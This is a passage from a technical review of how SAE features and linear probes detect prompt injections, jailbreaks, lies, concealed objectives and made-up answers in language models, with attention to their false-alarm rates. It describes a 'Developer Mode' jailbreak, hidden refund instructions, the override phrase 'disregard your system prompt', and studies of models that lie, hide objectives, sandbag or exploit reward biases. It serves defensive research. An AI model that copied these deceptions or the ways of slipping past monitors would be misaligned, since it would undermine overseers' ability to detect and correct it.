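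Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, built a detector on this kind of recognition, without an SAE and without examples of attacks. It protects assistants that have a narrow purpose, such as one that may only discuss recipes. The researchers collected questions that the assistant should answer and questions that it should decline, and calculated the average difference v between the activations for the two groups at each layer. For a new prompt with activation h, the score at that layer is

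score = h·v / ‖v‖

If h is (2, 1) and v is (3, 4), the score is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. A higher score means the activation lies further in the direction of forbidden questions. Attacks scored lower than plain forbidden questions, but in the later layers of the two models examined, they still scored well above permitted questions. In one example, an attacker told the recipe assistant that its restrictions no longer applied and asked for a reason to recycle. The model noted that recycling was outside its role and then answered anyway.

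Wang and colleagues report that their detector missed fewer than 1% of attacks and that about 30 pairs of questions are enough to build it. But the method depends on the attacker asking for something outside the assistant's purpose. Approving refunds is part of a refund agent's job, so a hidden instruction to approve one might barely raise the detector's score.

### Why features that stop jailbreaks can be poor detectors

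Researchers can also use features to change how a model responds to an attack, but the injection study suggests that success at this is not good evidence that the same features would detect attacks well. The researchers turned each SAE probe into a steering direction by summing the decoder directions of its 128 most heavily weighted features, each multiplied by its weight. They then asked the monitor whether the transcript contained an injection and steered it as it answered. The slow features had the largest effect at every distance. Standard SAE features had small effects or pushed the answer the wrong way, even though they were among the best detectors at the end of the untrusted material.

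Assogba and colleagues used steering to defend four models against jailbreaks. They compared each feature's average value on the words of a harmful request when the request was alone and when it was inside a jailbreak template. They selected the features that changed most consistently, then steered the model to reverse the change. They chose the features using only five templates, but the defence also worked against a sixth template, six methods that rewrite the request, and an attack that adapts to the model's answers. On these new attacks, the defence balanced safety and usefulness better than steering with raw activations did. This is good evidence that different jailbreaks change some of the same features.

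However, the defence never has to decide whether a prompt is an attack. Let s be the chosen change in each feature's value and α the strength of the steering. Assogba and colleagues add αs to the feature values, decode them, and add back the reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

new activation = h + α W_dec s

The second term is the same for every prompt. In the toy SAE from earlier, lowering feature 1 by 0.5 changes the activation (2, 1) to (1.5, 1) and the activation (0, 3) to (−0.5, 3), whether or not the prompt is a jailbreak. The defence therefore affects harmless requests too, and as safety improved, the models became worse at following instructions. Effective steering also often required tens or hundreds of features, so an engineer could not just put a threshold on the best one.

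A feature can pass the selection test and still be useless for detecting manipulated inputs. Suppose a jailbreak template raises a feature's average value from 1.0 to 1.2 on almost every harmful request. The change is consistent, so comparing each request with and without the template will reveal it. But if the feature's value on ordinary emails ranges from 0 to 3, no threshold will separate jailbreaks from harmless messages.

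Kumar and Ahuja looked for the features behind individual jailbreaks. They started with a harmful request the model refused and a jailbroken version it answered. At each step, they picked one feature direction at one token of the jailbreak and replaced the activation's component in that direction with its counterpart from the refused request. On a Llama model, an average of about six changes restored the refusal, which they judged by the first token of the model's answer. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

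In one case, a jailbreak told the model to operate in "Developer Mode" and got it to explain how to buy firearms illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One weakened a feature that fires on harmless requests for code. The other strengthened a feature that fires on harmful requests, at a token just before the answer. The jailbreak had weakened this feature there, so an alarm that checked it only at that token might have missed the attack. In an earlier layer, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last one strengthened a feature that fires mostly on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

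The researchers found these changes by comparing the jailbreak with the refused request. A company that receives only the jailbreak can't make that comparison, and an alarm triggered by the code feature would flag ordinary programming questions.

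## False alarms when manipulation is rare

Attacks are probably a tiny share of the traffic in most deployed systems, so even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Flagging some ordinary messages might be acceptable if attacks were common.

Suppose the company receives 1,000,000 refund emails, of which 100 contain a hidden instruction. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 90 of the attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless emails. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged emails are attacks, a precision of 0.9%, so a reviewer has to open about 112 flagged emails to find one attack. The table shows how precision changes with the false alarm rate if the detection rate stays at 90%.

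| False alarm rate | Harmless emails flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |

The first row shows the false alarm rate at which the ETH Zürich researchers measured their anomaly score. That rate would have to be more than 500 times lower for half of the flags to be right.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each attack it catches. Suppose a detector scores every attack above 99.9% of the harmless emails. Its AUROC is 0.999, about the same as that of Google DeepMind's linear probe on new kinds of prompts. But about 1,000 of every million harmless emails still score above each attack, so any threshold that flags the attack flags them too. Another detector with the same AUROC might score 999 of every 1,000 attacks above all the harmless emails and the remaining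 one below them all. This detector would make an excellent alarm, because it could catch those 999 attacks without flagging any harmless emails.

Accuracy is even less informative. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public challenge to attack an email assistant. About 0.8% of the submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second fully succeeded. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be more than 99% accurate at identifying successful attacks. If the refund company wanted alarms only for attacks that worked, it might have one real case per million emails instead of 100.

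Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless emails, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.009%, the company would need to test the detector on about 33,000 harmless emails that resemble its real traffic and get no false alarms.

### How errors add up over tokens and features

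Even a feature that fires wrongly on only one token in 100,000, ten times less often than in the earlier example, can cause many false alarms. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of 2,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A false alarm rate of about 2% means about 20,000 false alarms in a million conversations. To bring the rate down to 0.009%, the feature could fire wrongly only about once in 22 million tokens. The automatic labelling pipeline described earlier uses 10 million tokens, too few to check whether a feature meets this standard.

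Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. A company might want separate features for hidden instructions, role-play, encoded text and many other signs of manipulation. If it uses fifty, each wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of conversations.

Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these totals. If false firings come in groups of ten within the same conversation, the first feature flags about 0.2% of conversations instead of 2%. If all fifty features fire on the same harmless texts, together they flag 0.1%. But clustering also means that the same customers or subjects set off the alarm repeatedly.

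*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that a probe can raise far more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. The researchers built probes on raw activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe, which used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned directions, flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones.

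Averaging over the whole text avoids these false alarms but can hide an attack. A linear probe that did this flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99.13% of the long attacks. The researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. It flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3.03% of the long attacks.

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, using 16 at a time in training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a cut-off at zero would flag the single token but not the average. Training the probe this way helped it stop more attacks at the same refusal rate. An engineer could average SAE feature values too, but a feature may fire on only one or two tokens of a real injection, and averaging would then weaken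 the true signal as well.

### Text that mentions an attack

Many false alarms come from text that describes manipulation without attempting it. Security training materials quote attacks, news articles report them, and characters in novels deceive each other. A customer of the refund company might forward a suspicious message and ask whether it is genuine.

SAE features may be especially prone to false alarms because a good feature can respond to a concept in many forms. An alarm built on Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, could not distinguish an article about a vulnerability from a program that contains one.

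Simple text classifiers also mistake harmless prompts about attacks for actual attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes a classifier that gives each word a weight. It assigned a 72% probability of injection to a prompt that only asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" was risky, and 85% to a request for help making a system prompt more resistant to attacks. Among 872 difficult but harmless prompts from outside sources, 22.7% contained terms about overriding instructions.

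Language models trained to screen text do better but can still flag harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several of these models on NotInject, a set of such prompts. Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts in the set, but with so few prompts, its true false alarm rate on such text could still be close to 1%.

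Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested linear probes on the raw activations of six open models, using AgentDojo, a public test for AI agents. Earlier work had trained probes to separate the moment when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked run. Injections tend to come at predictable points and make the text longer, so a probe can learn these cues instead of the injection itself. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, with no access to the model, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

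The researchers then changed only the text, keeping the point in the run the same. A "clean twin" is the same point in a run of the same task without an injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. A "harmless instruction" is a request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. The researchers also trained a new probe, adding clean twins and look-alikes as harmless examples and plain-text attacks as positive examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across the six models.

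| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The improvement comes mostly from the added examples, because the new probe's slightly different classifier still flagged 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications when the researchers trained it on the old data. Each kind of example fixed a different problem. Adding only clean twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged, while adding only look-alikes reduced this to 12%.

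Even the new probe flagged a third of the harmless instructions in familiar applications. These are hard to tell from attacks because Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent to do something its user did not request. The same sentence can be harmless in one task and an attack in another, so a detector needs information about both the sentence and the task. In new applications, the probe raised fewer false alarms but missed more plain-text attacks, partly because its scores were lower overall.

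There seems to be no comparable test of how often SAE features fire on text that merely mentions manipulation. The closest measurement concerns backdoor triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the answer from English to French or German. They looked for features that fired on the last token of the phrase but not on requests for translation or on ordinary text from the models' training data.

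The results depended heavily on the SAE's layer and training data. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature at layer 15 had an F1 of 0.946 with the ordinary training data, about 0.02% of which contained triggers. The best F1 reached 1.0 when the researchers raised that share to about 1%, but a company can do this only if it knows the trigger. At layer 26, the best F1 with the ordinary training data was only 0.296.

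A feature with a high F1 can still raise many false alarms, because the harmless examples in this test are single tokens. Suppose a test has 1,000 triggered prompts and 1,000,000 harmless tokens, and a feature misses 54 of the prompts and fires on 54 of the tokens. Its F1 is 0.946, but if the false alarms are independent, it would flag about 10% of harmless 2,000-token conversations. Antoun and colleagues also removed text containing the trigger from the harmless examples, so the test excludes articles that quote it. This exclusion matters less for a backdoor than for an injection, because a quoted trigger may still set off the planted behaviour.

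### Adding a second check

A company can tolerate more false alarms if a flag leads to another check instead of a blocked payment. A fast detector can screen every email, and a slower one, such as a second language model, can then examine only the flagged emails. Kale and Vishwanath cite an estimate that a language model takes about a second per item. At that speed, checking the 10,089 flagged emails one after another would take about 2.8 hours, while checking all one million would take more than 11 days.

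Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. It then keeps 81 of the 90 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless emails that the first detector flagged. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, while the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. The second check cannot recover the ten attacks that the first detector missed.

This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, but emails that the first wrongly flags are often hard for the second too. In the Gemini study, both detectors flagged harmless cybersecurity questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened, more often than ordinary prompts. The rate rose from 0.7% to 6.71% for the preferred probe, and from 0.3% to 14.09% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to judge the text. If a second check kept 14% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 1,400 harmless emails would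 still be flagged, and only about one flag in 18 would be right.

A second detector that uses different information may make more independent errors. Anthropic found that its activation probe's scores correlated less with a separate language model's scores than two such models' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a separate language model also stopped more attacks than combining two language models. But the researchers measured these correlations on attempted jailbreaks, so the results do not show whether the detectors make different mistakes on harmless text.

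Anthropic's system sends a request to the second classifier when the probe score is high, then bases the verdict on a weighted average of the two scores. Google's system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the inputs in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second check, this combination had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. In Google's design, a harmless email with a very high probe score would be flagged without a second check.

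### Rates from systems in use

Anthropic ran its two-stage system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage, a linear probe on raw activations with no SAE, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Per million requests, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, but the technical paper defines this figure as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. Even at this low refusal rate, if 100 of a million queries were attacks and the system refused them all, 400 of its 500 refusals would be false alarms.

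The size of the improvement over Anthropic's previous system is also uncertain. The blog post reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to about 0.05%. But a comparison in the paper lists the previous generation at 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The same comparison lists a two-stage system without a probe at 0.036%. The final system refused slightly more requests than that one, but it used less compute and red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses in it.

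These figures are for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary conversations resemble such requests, but a prompt injection can look like any other instruction, so the same rate may be harder to reach when detecting injections. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than Anthropic's separate classifiers did. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products, a use closer to the refund case.

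The probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests also use raw activations. The published false alarm rates come from test sets and include 0.7% on ordinary prompts, 6.71% on security questions and 11.48% on longer harmless conversations about security. A rate of 0.7% would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. When choosing the threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a security question.

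A developer may accept more false alarms for a more dangerous model. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block more borderline requests than those for earlier models. It lists news, education and security awareness training among the harmless uses that the classifiers might block by mistake. The model's other filters made mistakes too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger such a switch. A company can accept more false alarms when a flag leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal, because the user loses less.

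As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a false alarm rate for an SAE detector on live traffic. Goodfire reports the detection rate and F1 of Rakuten's personal-data detector on real messages, but not the share of harmless messages it flags. The nearest figure for manipulated inputs is from Fomin's test, where an SAE probe wrongly flagged about 14% of the Enron emails. At that rate, the refund company would have to review about 140,000 of every million harmless emails.

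## Detecting lies and concealed motives

Templeton and colleagues warned that having a concept of lying is different from lying. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore activate on reports of fraud trials but not when a refund agent lies about the date of a customer's request.

### A game in which lying wins

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked labelled features while models lied in a game based on Secret Hitler, a board game in which players have secret loyalties. The prompt makes the model the hidden leader of the smaller side and includes an invented record of five rounds of play. In the sixth round, two players demand to know which side the model is on. The model wins if the others elect it president, so telling the truth would probably make it lose.

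All 38 models lied at least once, but a single lie is a low threshold, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly and treat winning as its only concern, so the result is weak evidence about how often models lie without these instructions. The game is still useful for testing a detector because the prompt states the model's true role.

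The researchers used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether those features fired during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

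This result doesn't show that the secrecy feature detects lies, because every player in the game has a secret role and the feature might fire just as strongly when the model tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report its value on honest speeches in the same game, or how often any of the features fired. An appendix describes two of the silent features as "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this refers to the lies or to the search for labels. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and that applies to the silent features too.

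They also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features, many of them labelled as related to deception. The model kept lying in nearly every case, whether they turned a feature fully up or fully down, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Turning down three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the answers much less coherent. Steering these features is therefore a poor way to prevent lies, but the features could still help detect them, since a feature can activate when the model lies without causing the lie.

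### Trades on inside information

The same researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted Llama's answers into trades, refusals, and cases where the model found a trade but did not carry it out. For each of about 65,000 features, they compared the average values for trades and refusals:

difference = |mean for trades − mean for refusals|

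In plots of the feature values, trades and refusals formed separate clusters. The features that differed most between the two were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions, and code for executing trades. An answer that places an order probably contains a quantity and a structured command, while a refusal is more likely to be ordinary prose, so the features may have separated the answers by topic and format. In the refund case, a feature for approval forms would also separate approvals from rejections, but it would activate on every honest approval.

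The two groups also don't separate lies from honest answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues labeled answers deceptive or compliant by whether the model traded, not by whether it wrote anything false. A broker who trades on a tip and openly admits to it breaks the rules without lying.

The clusters have not been tested as a classifier. The plots come from t-SNE, a method that arranges data points in two dimensions so that similar points end up close together. A plot has no threshold, so it has no detection or false alarm rate, and the researchers report no test on held-out answers. With so many features and so few prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance. A better test would hold out some of the prompts and include legal trades in the same format as the illegal ones.

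### Concealing an objective

Another experiment controls for the topic by comparing two answers to the same prompt. An independent researcher studied a public Llama 3.3 70B copy of the model from the hidden-objective audit, using 3,573 pairs of answers in which one answer conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The researcher averaged the layer-50 activations over each answer, computed 65,536 feature values from the average, and tested whether each feature differed between concealment and confession.

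Testing this many features can produce thousands of false discoveries. At the usual cut-off of p < 0.05, up to about 3,300 features would pass by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

The researcher reports that 43 features passed this stricter test, but one of the five listed examples has a p-value about six times the test's threshold.

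With a large sample, even a feature that is a poor detector can have a very low p-value. The strongest of the listed features had a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, which would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.58 if its values were roughly normally distributed. A classifier that combined all 43 features might do better, but the researcher did not build one.

Some of the features seem to respond to evasive wording. One fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on compliments such as "That's an excellent question". When the researcher ran the same answers through ordinary Llama, which has no hidden objective, the difference for the compliment feature was still half as large, so that half must come from the wording. The difference for another feature almost vanished, so it depends on the model's training.

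The features separated the answers only when the researcher analysed the assistant's words alone. Including the rest of the conversation removed the effect, probably because both answers in a pair follow the same conversation. If an answer makes up 50 of 500 tokens, averaging over all 500 shrinks any difference between the answers to a tenth of its size. A monitor for concealment should therefore analyse the agent's answer separately from the customer's email.

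In a follow-up, the researcher measured some of these features at three stages of the model's training. The model first learned about biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, and finally to resist questions about doing so. The table shows each feature's average value on answers that conceal minus its average on answers that confess.

| Feature | Ordinary Llama | After learning about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questions |
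|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature 33404 (no description) | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

The researcher concluded that the features for evasive wording emerged when the model learned to resist questions, not when it learned to exploit the biases. This conclusion fits the features for stock phrases better than those for compliments, which already separated the answers in ordinary Llama. The follow-up does not explain why the compliment features stopped separating the answers and later did so again. Because the answers were the same at every stage, the changes must come from the model, and a detector built at one stage could fail at the next. The pairs were also part of the data used to train the model to conceal its objective, so the features may not respond to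 new lies.

Features for evasive wording or mistakes can be useful leads even when they aren't signs of deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues examined models trained to do badly on tests. In two of these models, the most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. These features were less prominent in ordinary Llama, but an honest model that writes a faulty program might also activate them. The researchers disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped the auditors.

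### Linear probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, trained linear probes to detect deception. The Google DeepMind team cited this work as evidence that linear probes beat SAE probes. Apollo instructed the model to be honest or to deceive, gave it the beginnings of factual statements, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. It reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

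Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that Apollo's code set the threshold at the level that 1% of individual tokens exceed. Because the probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, the threshold should be the level that 1% of harmless responses exceed. With the threshold set correctly, the detection rate on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

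Setting a threshold from pooled tokens can make it too low if short responses tend to score high. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and two others have five high-scoring tokens each. The ten high-scoring tokens are 0.05% of the total, so the threshold can be below their scores. The detector then flags both short responses, which are 2% of the harmless ones.

### Telling a lie from an error or a role

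A false statement can be a lie, a mistake, or a line the model writes for a character in a story. Cooney and colleagues call a false statement a lie only if the model believes the statement is false when making it. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence automatically. A deception feature that did not activate in either case would be correct, but a test that treated every false statement as a lie would count this as a miss.

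A model's answer to the same question in a neutral setting can provide independent evidence of what it believes. Several studies use Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main data described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rules out simple ignorance but does not fully rule out role-play, because a model playing a character might adopt the character's false belief for the length of the conversation.

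The answer key can also be wrong. In another part of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it chooses a wrong answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons after answering correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the labels on Llama's replies. It disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. The checking model probably made some errors, but spot checks suggested that about a third of the underlying questions had faulty answers.

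A model's behaviour on other tasks can provide stronger evidence that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. In one example, the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery. The model used the feminine form "allée" for the user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On new questions where gender mattered, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained belief in 78% of cases.

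A test should also separate the lie from the situation in which it occurs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes data from Among Us, a game in which some players are secretly impostors. The data label each player's role separately from whether the player's statement is false. A detector can therefore be tested on impostors who tell the truth, a comparison missing from the test of the secrecy feature. Players who were not impostors rarely lied, so the researchers instructed models to make 1,616 false statements in that role.

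Researchers can test all these methods only on lies that some method already exposes, because to label a statement a lie they must first show what the model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack the examples they need to evaluate detectors, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but insufficient on their own.

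### Results on new kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE probes with linear probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data. They trained both on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table's last column shows results for a linear probe trained on the same kind of lie as the test. This probe used activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. All figures are AUROCs.

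| Kind of lie | Linear probe | SAE probe | Linear probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer about a dangerous subject | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous subject | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

SAE features gave no advantage, and both probes did about as well as guessing, or worse, on three of the four kinds of lie. The last column suggests that the activations contain useful information the other probes had not learned to use. But a probe trained on the same kind of lie may also pick up cues specific to that dataset. The faulty labels may partly explain the low figure of 0.61 for wrong answers.

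On the fourth kind of lie, the probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The effect was even stronger on Mistral Small 24B, where linear probes had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of about 0.87, but a company would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. Another possibility is that the denials resemble the cautious, honest answers in the training data.

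The comparison may also be a poor test of whether Gemma's features detect its own lies. Cooney and colleagues list the models trained to keep the user's gender secret for Liars' Bench, and Gemma 2 27B is not among them. It was therefore probably processing denials written by other models, and its activations could not contain the information stored in those models.

Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate detector for each of their 13 models trained to lie. These included the models with a secret belief about the user's gender, as well as models that invented academic citations or made deliberate mistakes in mathematics. The table shows the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

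| Detector | Lies in response to a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Linear or similar probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary requests and did not suit the scores Apollo's probe gave to models trained to lie. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these models. A fourth detector, a language model that examined the liar's written reasoning, reached 0.82. This figure overstates the method's performance, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They did not test SAE features on these models, so it is unknown whether a labelled deception feature would have activated.

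Some false reports can be detected without access to the agent's own activations, because the record of its work contradicts them. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes linear probes on the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of Gemini agents. The probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs containing falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. These false alarm rates are per turn, so they would be higher for a whole run. Such a monitor could detect the contradiction between the purchase date and the refund agent's claim, even if it could not determine why the agent made the claim.

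## Detecting answers and reasons the model made up

A model can also make something up without lying. For example, the refund agent might invent a delivery date, or cite real damage as the reason for a decision that the damage didn't affect. Even a perfect lie detector could miss both, because the model may have no information that contradicts what it writes.

### Whether a model recognises a name

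A common cause of hallucinations, or invented facts, is a question about a person or thing the model knows nothing about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found SAE features that indicate whether a model recognises a name.

They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the names in between. For every SAE feature, they then measured how often it fired on the last token of a name:

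score = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

A feature that fires on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones has a score of 0.7 for players. The researchers wanted a feature that works for all four kinds of name, so they picked the one whose lowest score across the four was highest. This feature fires on "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Reversing the subtraction gave them a matching feature for known names, which fires on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

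The researchers used steering to test whether these features affect the model's answers. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some of 100 questions about unknown names. With the "unknown" feature turned up, it refused almost all of them, and even refused a question about a famous basketball player. With the "known" feature turned up, it refused slightly less often, and in one case it invented facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The steering was also very strong, at about twice the length of the activation, so it may exaggerate the features' normal influence. A gentler test also supports the idea that the features affect answers. When the researchers removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

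Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and that turning up the "unknown" feature reduces their attention even when the name is known.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how recognising a name can lead a model to invent an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It probably recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, but could not recall any of his papers.

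An alarm on the "unknown" feature would probably have missed this answer, because the model had learned the name in training. It could also raise many false alarms at the refund company, because most customers are people the model didn't learn about in training. The feature might fire on their names even when the agent copies every fact correctly from the email.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers directly. They compared feature values just before the model answered, leaving out the questions it refused. The best feature in Gemma 2B's chat model had an AUROC of 0.73 for separating wrong answers from right ones. In ordinary text, it activates on, for example, statements that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This fits the idea that the feature represents missing information, but it is too weak a predictor to detect wrong answers reliably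 by itself.

### Combining features to detect factual errors

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, combined 100 features of Gemma 2 9B into a detector of factual errors. They chose features by how strongly each one favours the wrong answer over the right one. For a feature with value z and decoder direction d, the contribution is

C = z × d·(u_wrong − u_correct)

Here u_wrong and u_correct are the directions that make the model more likely to produce the wrong answer's token and the correct answer's token. If z is 2, d·u_wrong is 0.5 and d·u_correct is 0.2, then C is 0.6. The researchers need to know the right answer to choose the features, but the finished detector uses only the feature values.

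On HaluEval, the dataset that supplied the training examples, the detector had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best of eight other methods. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions not used in training, it had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the best other method. It detected 75.6% of the errors on TriviaQA, with an accuracy of 76.2%. Half of the answers were wrong, so it must also have flagged about 23% of the correct ones. Another table in *HalluSAE* gives a slightly higher accuracy for what appears to be the same test.

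The comparison should also include simpler methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. Both kinds of probe did far better than methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree, but those methods were weak baselines. The median gap was 0.453, so in at least half of the comparisons the sampling methods had an AUROC below 0.55, close to guessing.

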